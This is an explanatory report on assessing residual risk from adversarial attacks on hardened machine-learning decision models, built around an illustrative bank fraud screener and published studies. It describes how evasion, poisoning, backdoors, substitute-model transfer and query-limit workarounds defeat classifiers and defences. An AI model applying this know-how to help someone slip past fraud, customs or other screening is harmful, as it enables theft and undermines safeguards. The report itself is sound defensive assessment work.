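# Residual adversarial risk in hardened models: the attacks that remain and how to estimate their consequences

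## Hardened models, attack types and residual risk

A decision-support model is a model whose output informs or triggers a decision by a person or a larger system. Banks use such models to screen payments, customs services use them to choose which declarations to inspect, and hospitals use them to rank scans by urgency. Some of the people whose cases the model handles benefit from its errors, and some of them will try to cause those errors. Hardening is any measure, inside or around the model, meant to make that manipulation harder. No known measure makes it impossible, so an organisation that has hardened its model still has to work out what could go wrong and how much harm would result. Residual risk is the likelihood and consequence of harm that remain once the chosen defences are in place.

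An illustrative bank, whose figures are also illustrative, uses a model to screen payments. The model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, based on the amount, the recipient, the age of the account, the device and the recent pattern of activity. Payments that score below 0.8 go through immediately. The rest wait for an analyst, who releases them, blocks them or calls the customer. The 0.8 threshold is the model's operating point, and lowering it catches more fraud but also holds up more honest customers. Analysts see only the payments at or above the threshold, so a thief whose fraudulent payment scores 0.3 gets past both the model and the analysts. An honest payment wrongly scored at 0.9 takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

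Attackers have targeted a commercial detector of phishing web pages with nearly this layout. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts a 2023 case study of the detector by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues. Several models examine each page, and the pages on which the detector is uncertain go to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, Apruzzese's group found 100 adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone had altered to mislead the model. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The count does not give a success rate, because the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless.

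### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. Research on images has mostly looked for changes too small for a person to notice. A thief who alters a payment must instead make sure that the bank's systems still accept it and that it still delivers the money. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods built for images tend to produce impossible data when applied to network traffic. The same problem should arise with payment records, where, for example, a customer's age cannot be negative. But evasion does not require sophisticated methods. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving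 licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a model learns from or consults. The attacker may insert or alter training examples, or tamper with the model's parameters directly. Some poisoning degrades the model's performance overall, and some changes its output only on a few cases the attacker has picked. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples but leaves the victim's own process to label them. At the bank, a thief could run accounts that behave impeccably for months in a pattern the thief intends to use later. The exposed models are those that developers continuously update with fresh data. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

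A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. For the payment model, the trigger might be an unusual combination of amount and merchant code that forces a low score. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because a good trigger almost never appears in ordinary data. The attacker must influence both the training and the later input, so the obvious route is through a supplier of models or training data.

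Model extraction means learning a model's structure or parameters, typically by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. This method can't produce an exact copy, but an imitation that behaves similarly may be good enough. Extraction doesn't itself transfer any money, but it lets an attacker practise on the imitation in private.

An availability attack stops other people from using the system promptly and reliably. In one variety, the attacker sends inputs that take the model unusually long to process. Poisoning can have the same effect. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject so much legitimate mail that it became useless. At the bank, the analysts' time is the scarce resource, so an attacker can disable the screening by filling their queue with false alarms, even while the server runs normally.

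### What the attacker can see

How difficult these attacks are depends on the attacker's access to the model. White-box attackers have the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues assume they have full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and include attackers who know which defences they face. An attacker with the parameters can compute how each small change to the input affects the model's score, then keep changing the input in the direction that lowers it. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers assume it to see how a defence performs in the worst case.

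Black-box attackers see at most the model's outputs. Some see the score, and others see only the final decision. A bank customer usually learns only whether the payment went through, but even that can be enough for an attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. A thousand trial payments, each from an account the bank can freeze, are much harder to carry out than a thousand calls to an open online service. The attacker may prefer to train a substitute model, develop the attack on it, and then use that attack on the real model. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

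"Gray-box" access falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker might know which features the model uses, for example, or hold data similar to the training set. Vassilev and colleagues list finance among the fields where knowledge of the features matters. A former bank employee might well have that knowledge.

### What the main defences do

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. In each round, they generate altered inputs that mislead the current version, label them correctly and train on them, so the payment model learns from simulated frauds that are already disguised. Stronger simulated attacks produce a more resistant model, but the process is slow and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Protection also depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble real ones. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*,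 a literature review from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues call choosing representative attacks the main challenge and advise repeating the training as new attacks appear. They did not test the defences themselves.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a given input within a stated perturbation budget (the largest change the defence allows for) alters the model's output. Randomised smoothing uses a statistical proof. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain size could have overturned it. Formal verification derives the guarantee from the network's arithmetic, which takes so much computation that the method is limited to fairly small models. Both guarantees hold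 only for inputs on which the proof succeeds, and only for changes that the proof can measure, usually as a distance between two lists of numbers. There is no natural distance, for example, between a payment to a grocer and a payment of the same sum to an account opened yesterday. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, considered formal verification inappropriate for realistic attacks because these usually don't stay within such a distance bound.

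Input preprocessing simplifies the input before the model receives it. The best-known version, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes an attacker's fine adjustments, forcing coarser ones that a person is more likely to notice. The bank could do something similar by rounding amounts and sorting account ages into bands. This would lose information, and Brink and colleagues advise defenders to measure that loss along with the protection gained.

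Attack detectors try to recognise manipulated inputs and set them aside. One method runs the model on the original input and on a squeezed copy, and flags the input if the two answers differ much. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Florian Tramèr has since shown that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so a bank that cannot make its model robust does not get an easier problem by adding a detector.

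Controls around the model do not change its parameters. The bank can limit how many payments an account may attempt in an hour, watch for runs of near-identical attempts, withhold the model's score, restrict who may touch the training data, or have several different models vote. Rate limits most hinder attackers who learn by trial and error, and do nothing against an attacker who prepared the attack on a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the screening of suspicious queries.

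Vassilev and colleagues identify adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have proven resilient. Many others looked strong until somebody attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences in one project. The resilient defences also lower accuracy, and an assessor should record that loss alongside the benefit. If hardening takes two percentage points off the accuracy of a model that scores two million payments a day (illustrative figures), then even without an attack the bank gets 40,000 more wrong scores daily.

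### Inherent and residual risk

Residual risk is a general risk-management concept that also applies to machine learning. Risk managers use "inherent risk" for the risk before any controls and "residual risk" for the risk that remains with the controls in place. In *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, treats them, and then monitors the result. Hardening a model is a form of treatment. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) covers similar material for information systems, including residual risk.

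The bank's inherent risk is the losses it would expect if an unhardened model passed payments with no analysts, no rate limits and no checks afterwards. No bank has run that way, so the figure will be a rough estimate. Comparing it with the residual risk still shows which control is reducing the risk. Adversarial training, smoothing, preprocessing and detectors all reduce the likelihood that an attack succeeds. A cap on first payments to a new recipient limits the loss from a successful attack, even when the model fails completely.

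A residual-risk figure also depends on every assumption behind the defences. If the bank tested against changes only up to a certain size, the figure does not cover larger ones. Vassilev and colleagues observe that most defences are supported by experiments, not proofs, so a new attack can suddenly raise the residual risk even though nothing at the bank has changed. They decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, which in their view depends on the application. It may also depend on the law.

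### Two meanings of "risk"

An assessor who asks a machine-learning team for "the risk" may receive a number that measures something else, because the term has two meanings. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) compares them.

Researchers in the field mostly mean adversarial risk, the expected worst-case loss within a perturbation budget:

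$$AR(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(x)} \ell\big(M(x'),\, g(x)\big)\right]$$

For each input $x$ from the ordinary stream of cases, the formula uses the altered version $x'$ within the budget $\epsilon$ on which the model $M$ does worst. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output on $x'$ is from the correct answer $g(x)$, and the formula averages this loss over many inputs. With a budget of zero, the attacker can change nothing, so the formula gives the model's ordinary average loss.

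The operator of a model wants operational risk, which is the probability of damage times its size:

$$\text{Operational risk}(M) = P^{\text{dam}}(M) \times C^{\text{dam}}$$

Here $P^{\text{dam}}$ is the probability that an attack both fools the model and goes undetected, and $C^{\text{dam}}$ is the expected size of the damage, which Klemenc and Trittenbach treat as a constant. Their paper is mainly about estimating $P^{\text{dam}}$. They compute it over attacked inputs, so the product of the two is best read as the expected damage of one attempt. To estimate yearly damage, one must also know the number of attempts per year.

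The first formula does not give even an approximation of the second. It has no term for detection, so tests built on it in effect treat every change within the budget as invisible and every larger one as certain to be caught, which Klemenc and Trittenbach call a "stark simplification". It also has no term for how often attacks occur. Schwerdtner and colleagues accept the worst-case figure as a measure of the most an adversary could do on average, but hold that a general risk assessment has to weight each alteration by its probability. In their example, a self-driving car faces a 0.1% chance that somebody has doctored a street sign. In most published tests, the loss $\ell$ only counts right and wrong answers. For a model that informs a decision, Schwerdtner and colleagues propose that the loss should include the harm from the worse decisions that follow. Both papers have authors at the same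 Berlin company, neurocat, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but anyone can check which terms the formulas contain.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank's model has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 70%, robust accuracy being the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. These figures are illustrative too. Out of 1,000 test payments:

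| Outcome | Payments |
|---|---|
| Right, even under attack | 700 |
| Right, until the attack changes the answer | 250 |
| Wrong with no attack at all | 50 |

If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the adversarial risk is 0.30. Ordinary errors, which the model would make even if every customer were honest, account for 0.05 of that, and the attacker causes the other 0.25.

The 30% is the success rate across all 1,000 payments in the test, but a thief can choose which payment to submit and needs only one that works. If he can try out candidates in private, on a stolen copy of the model or a decent substitute, he can submit only one that worked there. With ten candidate frauds, each with an independent 30% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one works is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. Real candidates would resemble each other, so assuming independence overstates his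 chance, but it could still be far above 30%.

It could also be far lower. The tester's attack may have used parameters that the thief will never see, and some of the altered test payments may be ones that no customer could make. Accuracy also counts mistakes in both directions, so many of the 300 may be honest payments scored as fraud. Those are useless to a thief, though they could help someone who wants to overwhelm the analysts.

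The 30% also does not measure harm. Suppose the bank uses the same model for €20 phone top-ups and €50,000 supplier invoices, and in both uses one attempt in ten fools the model and goes undetected. The adversarial risk is 0.30 for each use, but the operational risk is €2 per attempt for the top-ups and €5,000 for the invoices. If the developers then retrain the model and raise its robust accuracy to 80%, adversarial risk falls to 0.20 for both uses. The one-in-ten figure might not change, for instance if the thieves had been exploiting the 50 ordinary errors.

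## Which attackers are plausible

An operational-risk figure estimates the loss from each attempted attack, so the assessor has to work out who would attempt one. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. A deployed system usually needs several threat models, one for each kind of attacker, and the assessor uses them to choose which tests are worth running.

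Researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object that most such descriptions cover only the model, while a real attacker faces a whole system, with other software in front of the model and rules or people behind it. They want a threat model to state what the attacker knows about each component, whether the attacker can read or change it, and what form of output the attacker sees. They also want to drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", because researchers use them inconsistently. An attacker who knows everything except the training data is "gray-box" in one paper they reviewed and "white-box" in another. An assessor can still use the terms as shorthand if the report states the attacker's actual access next to them.

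### Six questions for a deployed system

1. Which decision is worth corrupting? A wrong score that changes nobody's decision is worth nothing to an attacker, so start from the decisions and work back to the scores behind them.
2. Who gains, and how much? The attacker's gain can be much smaller than the victim's loss, and the gain limits how much effort he will spend.
3. What can that person alter? Go through every input and every source of training data. Mark the ones he controls, the ones he can only choose between, and the ones somebody else verifies.
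4. What does he find out afterwards? He may get a score, a decision, a delay that he has to interpret, or nothing.
5. How often can he try, and what does a try cost? Count accounts, working days and the chance of arrest as well as queries.
6. What easier route leads to the same end? If one exists, an attack on the model is less likely, however well it works in a laboratory.

At the bank, an attacker wants a fraudulent payment released without review, which requires a score below 0.8. A thief who has taken over a customer's account gains the amount of the payment, minus whatever he pays the people who move the money on. He chooses the amount, the recipient and the time. He can't change the age of the account, though he can pick an older one if he has stolen several. He learns whether the payment went through, but if it didn't, he can't tell whether the model, a fixed limit or an analyst stopped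 it. With 20 stolen accounts and three tries before the bank freezes each one (illustrative figures), he has 60 tries. It is easier for him to phone the customer, pose as the bank and talk her into sending the money herself. The payment then comes from her own phone and looks fairly ordinary without any tampering.

The answers differ for other attackers. The entries below are examples of the judgements an assessor would write down and then debate with the fraud team.

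| Attacker | Can alter | Finds out | Tries | Easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with stolen accounts | Amount, recipient, timing | Whether the payment went through | A few per account | Talking the customer into paying |
| Gang with its own accounts | The same, plus months of account history | The same | One or two per account, after a long wait | Buying established accounts from their owners |
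| Former employee advising thieves | The same as the thieves, but knows the features and the threshold | The same | The same | Selling customer data |
| Supplier of training data | Records and labels | Nothing directly | Once per retraining | Selling the data to thieves |

The assessor then has to turn these answers into a likelihood. Apruzzese and colleagues weigh an attack's benefit to the attacker against its cost to judge how likely it is, combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and only then ask whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. The method produces rough bands such as "likely" and "unlikely" rather than probabilities. The bands depend on the assessor's beliefs about attackers in general, and the evidence about them is limited.

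### How real attackers behave

Apruzzese and colleagues include staff from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, which gave them access to systems that academics rarely see. One of their three case studies describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks on automation, fake or stolen accounts, and account behavior, and then a content classifier. The automation check blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may lead to a ban one day and a CAPTCHA the next. Most research on evading spam filters assumes a single classifier that returns a result immediately. The case study supports the claim that spammers face these difficulties, but it doesn't show how well Facebook stops spam, because it has no figures on how much gets through.

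The 100 altered phishing pages come from the second case study. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most-targeted websites. Two of the researchers inspected these pages by eye and stopped when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), and 16 pages left out the company's name. An attacker can make all of these changes without knowledge of the model.

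The sample probably over-represents crude attacks because it leaves out pages that the detector passed with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how it was made.

The third case study is a public contest from 2021. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that each still looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. They had no access to the detectors' code, but after each query they saw the exact probability the detector assigned. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries for those 70 evasions, or fewer than five per evasion.

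A thief would envy the contestants, who saw precise scores and risked nothing by failing. Still, a limit of a few tries per account may not be much of an obstacle to somebody who understands the field. The contest also shows why the fifth question asks for more than a count of queries:

| Place | Queries | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, last submission on day 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
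| 4th | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably little human work |

By queries alone, the winning attack looks cheapest and the fourth-placed one about thirty times as expensive. A criminal who pays for people's time might rank them the other way round. (Some of the winners' 42 days went on waiting to see how their rivals did, so elapsed time is not a clean measure of effort either.)

### Few attacks, or few people looking

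In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The counts may be low because criminals seldom use such attacks or because victims seldom notice them.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that companies are poor at detecting attacks. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what stops companies from defending their models, and left security out of the job advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of attacks on machine-learning models. Only one had put a defence in place, and only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release. None monitored a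 model for attacks once it was in use. Some tracked accuracy or waited for clients to complain, which might reveal a poisoning attack that ruins the model but would probably miss a thief who needs only one wrong answer.

Some participants who felt safe had misunderstood the danger. One worked for a company that let outsiders query its models, yet believed that an evasion attack would require breaking into the company's internal systems. Another, who did data science for defence intelligence, reported seeing attacks "all the time", but this is one person's account, from a field where people expect and look for deception. The other participants were freelancers on Upwork, mostly young and male, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that they represent the profession. A large bank with a fraud department may well watch its models more closely.

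Even so, counts of public incidents are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. An attack reaches a database only if it survives several filters:

$$\text{reports} = \text{attacks} \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{traced to the model}) \times P(\text{published})$$

Each probability applies to the cases that passed the previous filter. Suppose victims notice one attack in five, trace one in ten of those to a manipulated model, and publish one in ten of those. There would then be 500 attacks for every public report. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good ones. An assessor who cites "no known incidents" as grounds for a low likelihood assumes that all three probabilities are fairly high.

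How easily an operator notices the model's misses varies a lot between uses. A bank eventually learns about much of the fraud its model missed, because customers complain when their money disappears. The bank can't tell from the complaints whether the thief shaped his payments to fool the model, but it can check those cases for runs of near-identical attempts just before the one that succeeded. A customs service gets no complaints about smuggled goods it cleared, so it would have to open a random sample of cleared consignments to find out what it missed.

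Mink and colleagues list three real attacks: attackers poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it labelled harmless files as malware, others got past the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers, and Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

### Attacks on military AI

Military systems face capable, highly motivated enemies, so they are a useful test of whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work outside it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could hide a valuable target from American AI. In their scenario, automated systems search aerial images, radar images and intercepted speech, and people review whatever the systems flag. The enemy has to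 use physical means such as stickers, reflectors or altered signals. An enemy who had already broken into the military's network could do more destructive things than fool a classifier.

They began by varying what the attacker knows. The target was a small image classifier that got 73% of ordinary test pictures right.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% |
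| The training data and the model's architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret gave the defender an advantage of ten percentage points. But the attackers could alter every pixel, and even the least informed one trained his substitute model on pictures much like the defender's. A thief without labelled bank payments would struggle to build such a close substitute. Zhang and colleagues call their own experiment simplistic and recommend repeating it on real systems.

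Zhang and colleagues used full knowledge of three detection models to design patterns that would stop those models from finding a vehicle. The patterns cut detection almost to zero when inserted digitally into images. For the field test, they put printed patterns on a Jeep and drove it through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The printed patterns confused the models only at some heights, and stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from the altitude of a real surveillance aircraft.

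They add that a pattern which fooled 99% of video frames would still leave the vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds. That calculation treats errors in successive frames as independent, which is unlikely.

In the radar test, simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles cut a detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the model on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56. The speech test used a system that identified Mandarin speakers with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack, which hides computed noise in the recording, lowered accuracy to 70%. Plain static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate by a tenth, a change that a listener wouldn't notice, lowered it to 32%.

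Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks endanger military systems less than the academic literature implies, because cruder methods take fewer resources and often work better. Their speech comparison is weaker support for this than it seems, because they tested the sophisticated attack on speaker identification, whereas Carlini and Wagner had designed it for systems that transcribe speech. Zhang and colleagues also mention a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which needs only queries and succeeded 70 to 100% of the time when other researchers played it through the air in a quiet laboratory. They thought that speech attacks might soon matter in practice.

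Little of the reassurance applies to the bank. The printed patterns failed because of distance and camera angle, which don't affect payments. The thief types his values straight into the system, and the model usually judges each payment once instead of thirty times a second. The finding about crude methods does apply, so a tester who tries only optimised attacks may miss the bank's equivalent of the lowered sampling rate.

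### Raff's grid of attacks and access

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and advise most companies against building a robust model. They classify attacks in a grid of three types and three levels of access. One type, "inversion", covers any attempt to extract a model or its training data.

| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
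|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success. An unrealistic attack is unlikely to happen unless the victim is negligent. A solvable attack could happen, but tools other than a robust model deal with it well. An impractical attack would work, but the information it needs takes the attacker too many resources to get.

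They argue that white-box attacks are impractical because anyone with that much access has simpler options. Somebody who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Inversion can be solved mainly through differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of randomness so that the outputs reveal very little about any one person in the data. They think a rival would do better to build a model than to steal one. They consider poisoning unrealistic because it often fails in thorough tests, and because a company can check who labels its data or go back to an older copy.

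That leaves evasion with partial or minimal knowledge. They cite 2021 work by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. They also give a break-even formula, in which a robust model is worth using only if attacks are frequent or costly enough to outweigh its loss of accuracy. They don't expect this to be true for most companies, and they prefer safeguards outside the model.

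Raff and colleagues say that the values behind the grid are their own judgements. They entered the share of predictions under attack as "low", "medium" or "approximately zero" without measuring it. They kept the grid unchanged in the peer-reviewed 2025 version, but added that it describes a generic, average company and does not show what is plausible for a specific one.

### Do most firms need a robust model?

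The advice fits many companies. Outsiders would gain nothing by interfering with a model that forecasts next month's demand from internal sales records, and they have no easy way to do it. Fraud, customs and benefits screening are different, because somebody profits every time the model misses a case. Raff and colleagues recognise this in the 2023 version, where they name governments, banks and suppliers of models to other companies as exceptions that should assess their models and harden the ones most at risk. The advice therefore does not apply to the illustrative bank, or to many other users of the decision-support models that this kind of assessment concerns.

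They also conclude from eight case studies that robust models help most when thieves have already stolen data or when customers hold a copy of the model. Both are white-box situations, which complicates the white-box column. In one case, researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, found the list of features that made it treat files as safe, and added such features to malware. They didn't need to break in to get a copy, because the company sells the product to home users. So the assessor should ask who outside the organisation has a copy of the model. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may be using the same one as dozens of other customers, any of whom could leak it.

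The argument about stealing models considers only thieves who want to compete with the owner, but a fraudster might want a copy to practise on. In another of the eight cases, researchers built a copy of the spam filter Proofpoint using information it left in email headers, developed an attack on the copy and then evaded the real filter. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because the attack left other parts of the product's defences untouched. That is a good reason not to worry too much about Proofpoint, but it doesn't show that attackers have nothing to gain from stealing a model.

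The 33% figure is the success rate for a single attempt. A thief with three independent tries at those odds would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The rate also isn't fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment, the least informed attacker did almost as much damage as the best informed. How much an attacker's limited knowledge reduces the risk depends on how closely an outsider can imitate the bank's data, which the bank has to test for itself.

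Poisoning deserves more caution than the label "unrealistic" suggests. Raff and colleagues found no examples by attackers with limited access, but they had excluded every incident that relied on human effort alone, including the corruption of Tay. Real attackers often work by hand, so that rule removes many of the cases an assessor most needs. In both the VirusTotal incident and the attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter, outsiders fed bad examples to a live system. Raff and colleagues favour putting a digital signature on each training record, which reveals any tampering after the record was made. Signatures don't protect against a gang whose accounts behave normally for months, because those records are genuine. Poisoning may be unrealistic for a model that a company trains once on data it controls, but the bank should still consider it for a payment model that retrains on customers' recent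 behaviour.

Only one of the eight cases involved the theft of money. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government facility's face recognition and collected $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, in-person registration or cryptographic keys rather than a more robust face recogniser, and they are probably right. The case also shows that a model can be an organisation's weakest point even if attackers fool it without computing anything about it, and that generative AI can produce the fakes they use.

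The estimate of how much effort an attack takes may be the part of these assessments that goes out of date fastest. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not his priority. He argued that computing the deceptive change was easy, and that the hard part was engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. AI coding assistants now do a good deal of this sort of engineering. None of the researchers here measured how much effort this saves an attacker, so a new figure would be a guess. But a bank that dismissed an attack in 2022 because it would take a skilled programmer several months should redo that estimate before relying on it.

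## Evasion attacks that still work after hardening

Once the assessor knows which attackers to take seriously, the next question is what they can still do to a hardened model. The best measurements come from image classifiers, because researchers have attacked well over a hundred of them in the same way. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank hardened classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks run by a tester who holds the model's parameters. These are the best results in their tables:

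| Test pictures | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, 10 classes) | 8 steps | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures, 100 classes) | 8 steps | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The budget is the most an attack may change each colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255. Few people would notice a change within this budget. The ordinary classifiers that RobustBench lists for comparison get about 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 77% of ImageNet images right without an attack, and 0% of either under attack. Hardening helps a lot, but hardened models under attack still get about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and two-fifths of ImageNet images wrong.

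These figures have improved slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model from 2019 in the table scores 59.53%, and the current leader dates from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes defences from 2025 and 2026 that reach only about 50% under AutoAttack, though it tests them on a mid-sized network chosen for comparing methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 hardened models from RobustBench and lists one at 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would put it first, but RobustBench's own table lists the same model at 73.10%. RobustBench accepts corrections from people who find stronger attacks, which may explain the difference.

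All of these figures assume an attacker who makes small changes, of one kind, to a picture the model would otherwise get right. Real attackers can break each of those assumptions, along with others that a defender might make about secrecy and access:

| What the attacker does | Assumption it breaks | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a larger change | Attackers stay within the trained budget | The parameters or a good substitute |
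| Makes a different kind of change | Real attacks resemble the ones used in training | Often just the ability to submit an input |
| Prepares the attack on a substitute model | Keeping the parameters secret protects the model | Similar data and some computing power |
| Adjusts the input after each response | Attackers get few tries, or learn little from each | Repeated use of the live model |
| Alters the object that a camera or scanner records | Printing, distance and lighting spoil the attack | The object itself |
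| Finds an ordinary error and repeats it | Errors don't recur on demand | Knowledge of past outcomes, or patience |

### Larger changes and different changes

Doubling the allowed change to an input can undo hardening almost completely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a classifier of small clothing pictures trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. It got 72.98% of the pictures right under attacks with that limit, but only 8.35% when the limit was 0.2.

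Developers can train against larger changes, but this lowers ordinary accuracy. *SORA* (2026) proposes a faster way to do adversarial training, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.85% to 67.66% as the trained budget rose from 4 steps to 16. Defenders therefore set the budget partly by how much accuracy they are willing to lose, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Changes to pictures have a natural limit, because a large enough change would alert anyone who looked. The illustrative bank has no such limit, because nobody looks at a low-scoring payment, so a thief can change it as much as he likes provided he still gets the money.

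Some models also lose protection faster than others as the attacker's changes to the input get larger. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted robust accuracy against the size of the change and found that the ranking of models depends heavily on the size chosen. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard budgets, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, with another measure of distance, 17 defences shifted by at least five. Buyers should therefore ask vendors for robust accuracy at several budgets, since the best model at one may be mediocre at another.

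Scionis and colleagues also point out that the available benchmarks leave out sparse changes, which alter a few pixels completely instead of altering every pixel slightly. Models that resist slight changes to every pixel may be much weaker against sparse ones. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, a hardened ImageNet model classified 30.5% of photographs correctly after an attack that could change only 50 of the 50,176 pixels in each.

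Hardening sometimes makes a model less accurate on distorted images. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, and the three hardened ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of natural distortions. But an attacker can choose the distortion and needs only one kind that works.

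Developers who try to train a model against every kind of change at once can't assume that each new attack they add leaves the earlier protection in place, because training against one attack can weaken the model against another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) studied this approach with 21 attacks. The researchers took a hardened CIFAR-10 model, trained it a little further against one attack, and then measured its resistance to the others. Some of the attacks were "semantic", meaning that they alter a broader property of the picture, such as its colouring. Extra training against small pixel changes helped against most semantic attacks, but extra training against most semantic attacks tended to weaken the model against pixel changes.

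Attackers can make crude changes to an image without access to the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), random noise fooled 36 vision models 8.0% of the time on average, pasted-in objects 23.0% and geometric masks 45.2%. These models had ordinary training, so the figures don't show how often the same changes would fool hardened models. The variation between models may matter more than the average, because the masks fooled the best model 4.1% of the time and the worst 89.1%. A developer can run this test with few resources, and nobody can predict a model's result from a published average.

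Adversarial patches are printed or pasted patterns that cover part of a scene. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested a range of models against patches that other researchers had designed for three older networks, with and without added noise. Transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other, resisted better than convolutional networks, which build up from local detail, but the paper still describes them as "not ready for the real world". It also tested patch detectors. The best detector on patches seen in training was not the best on unfamiliar ones, so a vendor's detection rate for known patches is weak evidence of how well its detector will catch new ones.

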